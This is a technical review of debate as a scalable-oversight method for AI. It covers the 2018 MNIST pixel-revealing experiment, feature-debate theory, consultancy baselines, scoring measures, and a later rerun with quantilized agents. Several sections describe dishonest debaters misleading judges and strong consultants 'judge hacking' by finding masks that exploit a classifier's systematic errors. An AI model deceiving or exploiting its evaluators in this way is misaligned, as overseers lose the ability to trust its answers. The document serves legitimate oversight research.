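# Debate experiments from MNIST pixels to language models: what carried over

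## What a debate experiment tests and how it is scored

Debate is a proposed method for training artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Two systems argue over a question before a judge, and each earns a reward when the judge decides for it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it in *AI safety via debate* as a way for people to supervise systems that know more or reason better than they do. Most of their paper is theory, but it includes a small experiment with MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. In the experiment, two search programs reveal a few pixels to a weak image classifier and try to steer it towards different digits. Researchers have since run debates between people and between language models (programs that generate text), mostly over reading comprehension and other questions whose answers the experimenters already know.

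### The problem and the game

People already train AI systems by scoring their outputs, which makes high-scoring outputs more common. The rater need not be able to do the task. For example, someone who could not write the control program for a robot's backflip can still see whether the robot landed one. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume more generally that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They say this fails for yes-or-no questions, because a bare "yes" gives the rater nothing to inspect, and they propose asking for an explanation as well.

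Explanations bring their own trouble. One may contain a mistake too subtle for the rater, who then rewards the system for sounding right. A second system could point out the mistake, but the alleged mistake may be no mistake at all, so the first system needs a right of reply, and so on. Irving and colleagues turn this regress into a game with five steps:

1. Both debaters receive the same question.
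2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum (one debater's win is the other's loss), and each debater plays to maximise its own chance of winning.

The running example is a debate between Alice and Bob about where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which is warmer and sounds better. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the express service takes only two weeks. They argue only about the point that decides the choice, without listing everything there is to know about the two places, and they stop when the debater who is behind has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A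 short exchange between strong players can therefore give evidence about a very large tree of possible arguments, much as an amateur can watch one game of Go between two professionals and form a fair idea of who is better.

The debaters need this exchange only during training. Afterwards a user can stop at step 2 and take the answer, because a debater that has learned to win should name an answer it could defend. This depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone. They say that whether the claim holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

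### The analogy with complexity theory

The theoretical case for debate comes from computational complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory it takes to solve or check them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm, H, that returns 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". H runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

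This judge, working alone on a question q, can settle whatever H(q) settles, which covers the problems in the class P. If one agent can show the judge a piece of evidence x, called a witness, the judge can also settle problems in the class NP, where the answer is yes if there exists an x such that H(q, x) = 1. Finding the witness may be very hard even though checking it is easy, as with a completed sudoku grid. If an opponent can then reply with y, the answer is yes if there exists an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1, so the first agent needs a move that survives every possible reply. Each further round adds another alternation of "there exists" and "for every". If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play lets the judge settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no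 limit on time.

Counting primes shows how debate can help a weak judge settle a question too large for it to work out alone. Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 2^30, which is roughly a billion. Alice states a total and the count for the lower half of the range, which fixes the count for the upper half. If her total is false, at least one of the half counts must be false too, and Bob names it. Alice splits that half, Bob picks again, and after thirty splits they disagree about one number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime. If Alice's total is true, Bob has no winning reply.

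Irving and colleagues present these results as analogies only. The theorem assumes debaters who play optimally and a judge who never errs on the step in front of it. Trained systems do not play optimally, and people make mistakes. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion (belief bias), and a debate may depend on a premise that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Much of human reasoning also does not split into halves the way a count does. It involves weighing many weak pieces of evidence together, or it depends on concepts the judge lacks, and a dishonest debater may build an argument so tangled that its opponent cannot find the flaw. The theorem gives a reason to think that a judge's weakness need not limit what it can supervise, but it does not estimate how often a person or a small classifier will decide correctly after six moves.

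### Hidden information in place of greater ability

A direct test of debate would need debaters that are clearly more able than their judge. In 2018 few such systems existed outside games like Go, and Irving and colleagues describe the AI systems of the time as mostly weaker than people. They therefore gave the debaters information that the judge could not see and limited how much of it the debaters could reveal, which they describe as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". In OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the full image stands for information beyond human scale, and each revealed pixel stands for a point made in discussion.

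The design works only if the fragments are genuine and limited in number. A debater may choose which pixel or which line of a story to show, but cannot forge one. Irving and colleagues remark that nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays covered. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) ran debates about short stories that the judge had not read. They point out that debaters with unlimited turns could reveal the whole story, which would leave no knowledge gap between debaters and judge to study.

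Hiding information from the judge is a narrow substitute for a gap in ability. A judge who lacks the text could probably answer once given it, but a judge facing a cleverer debater may miss the point even with all the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to the earlier experiments in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They added tasks in mathematics, coding and logic in which everyone sees the same material and the judge is often a weaker model than the debaters. These tasks don't show how large the gap is on a given topic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports a design that measures the gap by recording every judge's accuracy on the relevant topics before the debate starts and keeping the same debater throughout.

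Experiments also depart from the 2018 rules in how debaters get their answers. Under those rules, the debaters choose their answers and may agree. In most experiments, the researcher gives one debater the correct answer (the honest side) and the other a wrong one (the dishonest side). Irving and colleagues justify this by arguing that if the honest side beats any liar, then honesty is the best strategy, and an agent trained to optimal play would become honest. This argument requires the honest side to beat every possible liar, but an experiment with ready-made debaters samples only the lies those debaters happen to tell. Kenton and colleagues add that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only for debaters that have finished training against the judge, and they describe their own experiments, which prompt existing models without training them, as a proxy.

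### Comparison conditions

Judge accuracy after a debate means little without other scores to compare it with. The *unaided judge* sees only the question and the candidate answers, so its score shows how much the judge knew or could guess. The *fully informed judge* also receives all the hidden information, so its score is a practical ceiling. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) calls these the naive judge and the expert judge.

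*Consultancy* is debate without the opponent. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may question it before deciding. Michael and colleagues, who introduced the condition, had the consultant argue for the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. They doubled its length limits so that judges read as much argument per round as in a debate. They meant consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, that training produces models that merely sound truthful, and a consultant defending a wrong answer deliberately behaves like such a model. Consultancy is also close to everyday use, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses it to model any situation where a person must decide whether to accept one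 system's answer.

Consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Let c be the probability that the judge believes the consultant when it argues for the correct answer, and w the probability when it argues for the wrong one. Judge accuracy is then the average of c and 1 − w, or 1/2 + (c − w)/2. A judge who believes everything scores exactly 50%, however well informed the consultant is. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists such baselines among situations that can induce automation bias, the habit of deferring to a machine's advice. Kenton and colleagues concede that, for this reason, a win over consultancy is modest evidence for debate. They would consider it strong evidence if debate clearly beat the unaided judge or matched the fully informed one.

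In *open consultancy* the agent chooses which answer to argue for. Kenton and colleagues approximated this by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The model's choice was correct on 88% of questions in the tasks with a hidden article, 84% in the text-only tasks without one, and 71% in the tasks with images. They built *open debate* in the same way, with one debater arguing for the answer it would have chosen and its opponent arguing for the other.

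### The measures

Most studies report *judge accuracy*, the share of questions on which the judge ends with the correct answer. This score can mislead. A judge who believes everything scores 88% when facing an open consultant that chooses correctly 88% of the time, even though the judge has contributed nothing. The discussion under the forum post *When does debate help a weak judge* gives macro-F1 as an alternative, because one-sided argument makes judges more willing to agree, and plain accuracy can hide whether they err by accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones. The F1 score for a type of verdict combines how often that verdict is right when the judge gives it with the share of cases deserving it that receive it. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts. The judge who believes everything gets about 0.94 for the first and 0 for the second, so its macro-F1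 is about 0.47.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses macro-F1 on programming problems. Debate's lead over consultancy fell from 0.140 to 0.033 when a judge as large as the debaters replaced a smaller one, so a reported gain is specific to the pairing of judge and debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) instead uses the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when the verdicts carry no information about the truth.

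*Selection accuracy* is the share of cases in which an agent free to choose its answer commits to the correct one, regardless of the judge's verdict. It is directly relevant to a system in use, where people take the answer from step 2 without holding a debate. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a later rerun of the pixel game, uses it as the main measure. In one version of that game, the agent committed to the right digit on 93.8% of images, while the judge, using only the revealed pixels, named the right digit on 58.4%.

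To compare results across tasks of different difficulty, researchers can use the *gap recovered*, the share of the possible improvement over the unaided judge that debate delivers:

gap recovered = (accuracy with debate − unaided accuracy) / (fully informed accuracy − unaided accuracy)

In a hypothetical case, the unaided judge scores 50%, the fully informed judge 90%, and the judge of a debate 70%, so debate recovers half the gap, or 20 of the 40 available points. If the fully informed judge scored only 75%, the same debate would recover four fifths of the gap. The ratio is therefore unstable when the two baselines are close, and it is negative if the judge scores lower with debate than without it. It also can't be calculated without a score for the fully informed judge. Kenton and colleagues could run that condition only on tasks with a hidden article, because on the other tasks the judge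 already had everything the debaters had.

*Honest win rate* is the share of debates in which the judge decides for the honest side. It equals judge accuracy if the researcher assigns the sides and the question has only two possible answers, because the honest side then argues for the correct answer and the dishonest side for the wrong one. To measure a particular model's persuasiveness, Khan and colleagues instead calculate that model's win rate by having it argue both answers and averaging the results, which doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. A model debating a copy of itself always scores 50% on this measure, even if the judge is right every time.

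Once debaters choose their own answers, honest win rate and judge accuracy can differ. If both debaters name the correct answer, the judge is right whoever wins, and if both name wrong answers, there is no honest side to win.

The honest win rate and the judge's accuracy can also differ when there are more than two possible answers. A classifier that sees a handful of pixels might rate 8 the most likely digit, then 5, then 6. If the honest side has claimed 5 and the dishonest side 6, the honest side wins because 5 outranks 6, yet the classifier would have answered 8 on its own. Random guessing succeeds half the time between two digits and a tenth of the time among ten, though a dishonest side that can pick the most plausible of nine wrong digits partly offsets the advantage of having only two options. The best-known result of 2018 compares the two measures. The classifier's 59.4% on random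 pixels is its accuracy among ten digits, while the 88.9% it reached through debate is an honest win rate between two.

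## The 2018 MNIST experiment: revealing pixels to a fixed classifier

The 59.4% is the accuracy of a small neural network that Irving and colleagues trained before any debate took place. MNIST images are 28 by 28 pixels and mostly black, with the digit in white. The network learned to name the digit from six randomly chosen nonzero pixels (pixels that are not fully black). A second network learned the same task from four pixels.

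Each network received two grids the size of the image. One marked the visible pixels, and the other gave their brightness, with zeros everywhere else. The architecture came from a TensorFlow tutorial, with only the input changed. The six-pixel network trained for 30,000 batches of 128 images and the four-pixel network for 50,000, with new random pixels chosen each time an image appeared. After training, the six-pixel network classified 59.4% of images correctly, and the four-pixel network 48.2%.

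From then on the judge network stayed fixed. Irving and colleagues considered training it together with the debaters but rejected this as a particularly bad test, because anyone who updates the judge during debates must already know the right answers, and debate is meant to work without them. The drawback of a fixed judge was that it had learned what randomly chosen pixels imply about a digit, while debaters choose their pixels on purpose.

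### The game and the search

Both debaters see the whole image. One argues for the correct digit and the other for a wrong one. They take turns revealing a nonzero pixel, so in the six-pixel game each side reveals three. The network then gives each of the ten digits a logit, a raw score that rises with how well the digit fits the visible pixels. With precommitment, both sides name their digits before the first pixel appears, and the side whose digit has the higher logit wins, regardless of the other eight logits.

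In their announcement of the work, Irving and colleagues illustrate this with an image of a 5. Alice, the dishonest debater, claims it is a 6 and reveals pixels along the bottom curve, which a 6 would share. Bob claims it is a 5 and reveals pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have no ink. After six pixels, the network ranks 5 above 6, and Bob wins.

The experiment also includes a version without precommitment, in which the dishonest side names no digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of all ten logits, and the dishonest side wins if that digit is wrong, so it can change its target during the game.

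Neither debater is a trained model. Both use Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses a move by trying out many continuations of the game. Before each move the program runs 10,000 of these, called rollouts. A rollout adds pixels for both sides until it reaches the limit, and then the judge network scores the finished set. To decide which pixel to try next, the search uses a rule from AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which adds an exploration bonus to a pixel's average result so far:

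U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

Here s is the position (the pixels revealed so far), a is a candidate pixel, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried that pixel from that position, and the sum runs over all candidates b. The bonus is large for a pixel the search has rarely tried and shrinks each time the search tries it. AlphaGo Zero gets P from a neural network that predicts which moves are promising. The pixel game is small enough not to need one, so P is 1 divided by the number of nonzero pixels. The constant c is 1. After the 10,000 rollouts, the program reveals the pixel it visited most often.

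If a digit has 100 nonzero pixels, there are about 860 billion possible sequences of six pixels at the start, and 10,000 rollouts cover a tiny fraction of them. Before the fifth move, there are only 96 × 95 = 9,120 ways to finish the game, so the search has enough rollouts to try nearly all of them. Play should be close to perfect near the end and weaker at the beginning.

To model precommitment, Irving and colleagues played nine games on each image, one for each possible lie, and counted the image as a win for the dishonest side if any of the nine lies won. Taking the best of nine results favours the dishonest side whenever the search is noisy. If the honest side lost 1% of games by chance, it would lose at least one of nine games on almost 9% of images. They therefore averaged three games for each lie, using different random seeds. Averaging raised the honest win rate from 87.7% to the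 headline figure of 88.9% with six pixels, and from 83.8% to 85.2% with four.

All the games used images from the MNIST test set, which the judge had not seen in training. The debaters ran a new search on each image with full access to the judge, so they did not need to generalise between images. Irving and colleagues describe this as the limiting case in which the debaters have no generalisation error but the judge does.

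### The results

| Pixels | Judge accuracy on random pixels | First to move | Honest win rate without precommitment | Honest win rate with precommitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | honest side | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | | dishonest side | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | | mean | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | honest side | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | | dishonest side | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | | mean | 74.4% | 88.9% |

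In every version of the game, the honest side does better when it moves second. Irving and colleagues explain this with a strategy-stealing argument. If a debater has a winning plan for moving first, it can also win when it moves second by ignoring its opponent's latest pixel on each turn and making the move the plan calls for. The judge sees only the final set of pixels and not their order, so the outcome is the same. The argument doesn't address the case where the opponent has already revealed a pixel that the plan calls for. Without precommitment, moving second gains the honest side 14.1 points with six pixels and 17.4 with four. With precommitment, it gains about 3 points in both games.

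The honest player's lowest win rate in the table is 51.0%, in the four-pixel game without precommitment where it moves first. A judge shown four random pixels is right 48.2% of the time, so the honest player's choice of two pixels only just offset the dishonest player's choice of the other two.

### Why naming the lie in advance matters

Precommitment moves the honest win rate more than anything else in the table, by 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 with four. An invented game with one move each shows how. The true digit T and two wrong digits, A and B, all start with a score of 0. Four pixels are available:

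- p lowers A by 3
- q lowers B by 3
- r raises A by 2
- s raises B by 2

The honest side moves first, each side reveals one pixel, and the effects add up.

Suppose the dishonest side must name its lie first and names A. The honest side reveals p, which lowers A to −3. The dishonest side's best reply is r, which raises A to −1, still below T at 0, so the honest side wins. If the dishonest side names B instead, the honest side reveals q. The reply s leaves B at −1, so the honest side wins again.

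Now let the dishonest side wait. The honest side has four possible openings, and each of them loses:

| Honest side reveals | Dishonest side replies | Final scores |
|---|---|---|
| p | s | T 0, A −3, B 2 |
| q | r | T 0, A 2, B −3 |
| r | s | T 0, A 2, B 2 |
| s | r | T 0, A 2, B 2 |

The evidence is the same in both versions, but with precommitment the honest side can use a different plan to beat each lie, while without it one plan has to beat them all. Any plan that beats every lie would also work against whichever one the opponent commits to, so under perfect play precommitment can never hurt the honest side. In the real game, the honest side has three pixels to counter nine rival digits, and the network's logits do not add up as neatly as these scores, but the honest side faces the same difficulty without precommitment.

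Irving and colleagues connect precommitment with their theoretical case for short debates, in which naming the argument in advance reduces what the debate has to cover. By the same rule, Alice should lose in their holiday example if she switches from Alaska to Hawaii after Bob has answered with Bali, because Bali was a sufficient answer to her original claim. They therefore regard the version with precommitment as closer to debate as intended, and include the version without it for illustration.

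### Reading the headline

The abstract of the 2018 paper reports that a classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%, but the first figure is for choosing among ten digits and the second is for choosing between two.

Without precommitment, the honest side wins exactly when the true digit has the highest of the ten logits. The random baseline uses the same test, so debate's 74.4% is a ten-way accuracy that can be compared directly with the baseline's 59.4%. Debate therefore adds 15.0 points with six pixels, about half the headline gain of 29.5. With four pixels it adds 11.5 points, under a third of the headline gain of 37.0. These are still real gains, achieved while an opponent chose half of the judge's pixels to mislead it.

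The dishonest side can choose among nine lies, but how much this offsets the easier test depends on when it must choose. If it chose after seeing six random pixels, it would win whenever the true digit was not ranked first, so the honest win rate would again be 59.4% and the two tests would be equivalent. With precommitment, it must choose before any pixels are revealed. The matching baseline would fix the best lie for each image, then reveal six random pixels and compare the logits of the two named digits. The honest side would win at least 59.4% of the time, since a true digit that ranks first of ten also beats any single rival. It would probably win a good deal more often, since many of the network's mistakes would involve a digit other than the chosen lie. Irving and colleagues did not report this figure, so we cannot tell how much of the 14.5-point difference between 74.4% and 88.9%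 comes from better-aimed evidence and how much from the easier test.

The 88.9% is also not the network's own accuracy after a debate, since each image produces nine games with nine different sets of pixels. On roughly that share of images, the true digit beats every rival, so a debater that plays well and can choose its digit should choose the true one. On the remaining 11.1%, at least one wrong digit beats the true one, although that digit might itself lose to another. The figure is therefore a rough indication of the debaters' selection accuracy, which the 2018 experiment did not measure. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* does measure it, and adds the one-sided baseline that the original lacked.

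### Where the lies succeed

On random pixels, the network's mistakes are scattered over many pairs of digits, whereas successful lies with six pixels and precommitment cluster on 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues note that passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 works particularly well.

They think the likely cause is the rule that debaters may reveal only nonzero pixels. On a calculator display, a 5 is an 8 with two strokes missing, and a 4 fits wholly inside a 9. The same is roughly true of handwritten digits. Nearly all the ink in a 5 could also be part of an 8, so the honest side can reveal very little that counts against 8. A blank, black pixel in the lower left, where an 8 would have white ink, would be good evidence, but the rules don't allow the honest side to reveal it. Passing off an 8 as a 5 is much harder, because the honest side can reveal ink where a 5 has none.

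A judge that took into account how the pixels were chosen could still have detected some of these lies. If the image were an 8, the side arguing for 8 would have a strong reason to reveal a pixel from the lower-left stroke, since that would rule out a 5. If it reveals three pixels and none is from that stroke, this is evidence for a 5. The 2018 judge could not make this inference because it was trained on randomly selected pixels, where the lack of a lower-left pixel meant only that none had been selected.

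### What the design guaranteed

Much of the result depends on conditions built into the experiment. The revealed pixels were always genuine, and because the game had no language, the dishonest debater could not describe them falsely. Irving and colleagues also built a website where people debate in words whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and there the debaters may lie about everything except the revealed pixel.

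Both sides also played well, and equally well, because the same search with the same number of rollouts chose the moves for each. Irving and colleagues say that debate relies on this rough equality, since a debater that is much stronger than its opponent may be able to tell lies that the opponent cannot refute. They also worry that in self-play training, both debaters might learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then go back to lying and win for a while. Search avoids this problem because it starts from scratch on every image.

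The dishonest side had only nine wrong digits to choose from, so the experiment could test the honest side against every possible lie, as the argument for assigning roles requires. This is impossible for a question with an open-ended answer, or for a reading-comprehension question where the dishonest side can defend one wrong option with any number of arguments. The digit game also had an undisputed right answer, which the honest side knew for certain.

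Finally, the judge did not start the debate with a belief about the image. Human judges are prone to belief bias, and Irving and colleagues suggest remedies that include taking a majority vote among several judges, giving more weight to better judges, and identifying and avoiding questions that people cannot judge reliably. The classifier did not have this bias. It had systematic weaknesses, as the eights and nines show, but it had no motive to prefer a particular answer, and the sixth pixel could affect its output as much as the first.

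The announcement calls the experiments "quite preliminary", which seems right. They show that the honest debater has an advantage with one kind of evidence and one judge, under deliberately controlled conditions.

### When revealing evidence favours the truth

Irving and colleagues' intuition is that the honest side wins because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly support the truth than pixels that convincingly support a lie. This is plausible for digits, but it is hard to know how far it extends. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) turned the pixel game into a mathematical model to find out.

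They call the model feature debate. A world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, much as an image is a list of brightness values. A question is a function f that assigns every world a true answer between 0 and 1. The two debaters know the world. They state answers a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing the true value of one feature until each has revealed N. The judge knows in advance how likely each possible world is. Its final belief, written f̂, is the average of f over the worlds that fit the revealed features, weighted by how likely they are. The first debater's score is

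|f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁|

and the second's is the negative of that, so each gains by having its answer closer to the judge's belief. A debate is truth-promoting if optimal play leads only to correct answers, whichever world turns out to be the actual one.

Kovařík and Carey show that when each debater can reveal N features, debate is truth-promoting if the true answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can reveal all of them without help. If the answer depends on N + 1 features, the error can be 1, the largest possible, in the worst world, and for some questions it is 1/2 on average. A handwritten digit has far more than three relevant pixels, so the guarantee does not cover the six-pixel game, in which each debater reveals three. The 2018 results are evidence that debate works better on typical digits than in the worst case.

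Three kinds of question produce the failures. In the first kind, one side needs a longer argument than the other. Suppose the answer is 1 if ten features all equal 1 and 0 otherwise. Each feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and all ten are in fact 1. With three reveals, the honest side can show three of them, while its opponent reveals irrelevant features. The other seven remain unknown, so the judge gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 128, even though the dishonest side has not had to argue for anything. The 5 that passes for an 8 is a similar case, because the rules there also make one side's case harder to show than the other's.

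In the second kind, the debate never settles. Suppose the answer is 1 if an odd number of the features equal 1, and 0 if the number is even. As long as one relevant feature is hidden, either answer is possible, so a judge who starts with even odds on each feature stays at 1/2 throughout. If the judge instead expects nearly every feature to be 0, it switches from almost certain of one answer to almost certain of the other each time a 1 is revealed, and whoever speaks last wins.

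The third kind allows stalling. The dishonest side reveals an unlikely flaw in the honest answer, and the honest side can respond only by revealing an equally unlikely fix. This returns the judge to its original view but uses up one of the honest side's turns. If there are several such flaws, or if each takes several reveals to explain away, the dishonest side can stall until the debate ends.

Kovařík and Carey's analysis implies that moving second never puts a debater at a disadvantage, and that if swapping the order of play would shift the judge's final belief by δ, the possible error is at least δ/2. A large gain from moving last therefore suggests that a debate is not tracking the truth. The bound does not carry over directly to the pixel game, which scores wins rather than distances, but the heuristic still identifies the better version, the one with precommitment. The order of play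 is worth about 3 points in that version, compared with 14 to 17 points without precommitment, where the dishonest side often wins.

Their most favourable case is independent evidence, in which each feature counts for or against the answer by a fixed amount, whatever else the judge has seen. It is convenient to measure belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it, because independent pieces of evidence then simply add. Each debater reveals its strongest pieces, the order of play makes no difference, and there is exactly one optimal answer to give. In log-odds it is

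p₀ + (the N strongest pieces for) − (the N strongest pieces against)

where p₀ is the judge's starting belief. The error is the difference between the evidence that each side has left unrevealed. Truth does well when the few strongest pieces carry most of the weight, or when the leftovers on the two sides are about equal.

A short debate can still mislead the judge even when nobody lies or makes a mistake. Suppose the judge starts at even odds, ten pieces of evidence with strength 1 support the true answer, and two pieces with strength 3 support the false one. All the evidence adds up to 10 − 6 = 4, which gives the truth a probability of about 98%. With two reveals each, the evidence shown adds up to 2 − 6 = −4, and the judge gives the truth about 2%. The judge does not favour the truth until each side has seven reveals. Cases with many weak signs for the truth and a few strong misleading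 ones are fairly common outside the model. Pixels are also not independent, because two neighbouring pixels in the same stroke add little more evidence than one.

Kovařík and Carey also consider arguments that each reveal only part of a feature. If each feature counts for at most half as much as the one before, debate gets approximately the right answer long before it has covered everything. The honest side can cover the important features first and in most detail, and the rest cannot change the answer much.

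Two simplifications in the model closely match the 2018 experiment. First, the judge treats revealed features as if they were picked at random, ignoring that debaters chose them to win. Second, debaters can only reveal features, so they cannot make a broader claim, such as that a brown patch in a photograph is a dog's ear, which an opponent could then test against other parts of the picture. Kovařík and Carey think that making such claims, and being held to them, is probably critical to whether debate works at all. In the pixel game, the only such claim each side makes is the digit it names at the start.

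## A later rerun of the pixel game with a one-sided baseline and trained judges

The 2018 experiment compared debate only with random pixels, so it could not show whether the gain came from having an opponent or from letting a program that sees the whole image choose the pixels. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* was designed to separate these explanations. It adds a one-sided baseline, consultancy, and runs the game both with a frozen judge, as in 2018, and with judges that learn from the games they judge. It is a post on the forum LessWrong and not a reviewed paper, but it was published with its code, trained judges and result files.

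### The rebuilt game

The rerun used three standard image collections with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each image was shrunk and divided into 36 cells, of which the players revealed four. The judge saw those four cells, with everything else set to zero. A mask is one choice of four cells, and each image has 58,905 possible masks. Players could pick any cell, whereas the 2018 debaters could reveal only ink.

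Each collection also comes in a "whitened" version, transformed so that all ten classes have the same average image and the same correlations between pixels. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixels then does no better than guessing, so the judge has to rely on subtler structure. The transformation depends on each image's true class, even for test images, so it may also add clues about the class. A network that sees whole images scores 97.0% on whitened FashionMNIST and only 90.5% on the original.

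The judge is a small image classifier trained on random masks. On MNIST it classifies digits correctly from a single random mask 60.6% of the time, close to the 59.4% that the six-pixel judge scored in 2018. When a program instead picked, for each image, the mask that made the judge most confident in the whole-image network's answer, the judge scored 99.2%. Four cells are therefore enough if they are chosen to help the judge.

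In the actual games, the agents play only to win. The consultant searches every pairing of a class with a mask and plays the pair the judge scores highest. This is open consultancy, because the consultant isn't assigned an answer. In debate, the proposer names a class and the opponent tries to undermine that claim. In the two-turn version, the proposer reveals two cells and then the opponent reveals two. In the four-turn version, they alternate single cells, with the proposer first.

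Both debaters play perfectly against the frozen judge, which is feasible because there are only about 1.4 million ordered choices of four cells. The program scores every mask once, then works backwards using exact minimax. It finds the opponent's best reply to each possible reveal, then the proposer's best reveal given that reply, and finally the class with the highest guaranteed score. This removes the search noise that Irving and colleagues had to average away.

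The experimenters tried three scoring rules. Write s(a) for the judge's score for the proposer's class and s(b) for its score for the opponent's.

- **Asymmetric:** the opponent names no class. The proposer's payoff is s(a), and the opponent tries to make it as low as possible.
- **Symmetric:** the opponent names a class after hearing the proposer's and before any cell appears. The payoff is s(a) − s(b).
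- **Last:** the payoff is the same, but the opponent names its class only after all four cells are visible.

The asymmetric rule makes criticism easy because the opponent never has to defend an alternative, and this may leave the judge too doubtful of good answers. The other two rules make the opponent commit to an alternative. All the frozen-judge games use the asymmetric rule because the frozen judge has no input for a second class.

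### A dial for how hard the agents optimise

The experimenters also used quantilization, rather than the length of the search, to test what happens as the agents grow stronger. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, ranks the actions by value, and picks at random from the top fraction q, so no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the trusted distribution. If one mask in 10,000 badly misleads the judge, an agent that picks from its top 1% of masks will show a misleading one at most 1% of the time, while an agent that always takes the top-ranked mask might show one every time.

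In the pixel game, the trusted distribution is a uniformly random choice of cells. For each class, the consultant ranks all masks by how strongly they support that class and keeps the best k. It names the class whose best k masks have the highest average score, then shows the judge one of those masks at random. With k = 1 it is a full optimiser. Debaters likewise choose at random among their best k moves at each turn. The experimenters concede that this is an odd model of a weak player, because each agent still predicts exactly how every later move will be randomised.

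At the weakest setting, every mask is equally likely. The agent names the class that the judge favours on average over all 58,905 masks, and the choice of evidence no longer matters. This new baseline, the random-mask ensemble, identifies the right digit on 93.5% of MNIST images, compared with 60.6% for the judge given one mask. A single mask may miss the part of a digit that identifies it, but different masks lead to different errors, which largely cancel out in the average. Only the agent can compute this average, because the judge never sees the whole image.

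### Strong agents against a frozen judge

The table gives selection accuracy, except in the column for one random mask, which gives the judge's own accuracy.

| Images | One random mask | Random-mask ensemble | Consultancy, full strength | Two-turn debate, full strength | Whole-image network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% | 99.7% |
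| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.5% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

As the consultant goes from the weakest to the strongest setting, consultancy's selection accuracy falls on all six sets of images, by 3.1 points on MNIST and by 22.8 on whitened MNIST. On whitened FashionMNIST, the strongest consultant names the right class less often than the judge would from one random mask. This is judge hacking, or winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors instead of by being right. The judge was trained on random masks, and a few of the 58,905 masks make it very confident in a wrong class. Consultants search for masks like these, and stronger consultants find them more often.

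Debate stays roughly flat. At full strength it ends between 4.0 points below the ensemble and 1.8 above it, and 4.8 to 22.9 points above full-strength consultancy. The opponent controls half the cells, so the proposer cannot force the one mask that would fool the judge. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found a similar difference with language models in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. Judges became more accurate when debaters were trained to win, but not when consultants were trained to persuade.

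Debate compares much less favorably with the ensemble. The experimenters kept both debaters equally strong and looked for the strength at which debate did best. Its margin over the ensemble was largest on whitened FashionMNIST, at 2.9 points, followed by 1.9 points on MNIST and under one point on the other four sets. A consultant at its weakest setting thus does nearly as well as the best debate, and on whitened FashionMNIST both remain more than 20 points short of the whole-image network. Debate still has a practical advantage, because consultancy comes close to it only if someone knows to keep the consultant weak, while debate needs no such tuning.

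On five of the six sets, the judge's accuracy under consultancy first rises as the consultant learns to pick clearer cells, then falls once the consultant is strong enough to exploit the judge. The peak comes 78 to 95% of the way to full strength. With each protocol at its best strength, consultancy gives higher judge accuracy than debate on four of the six sets, and debate leads on the other two by at most 1.2 points.

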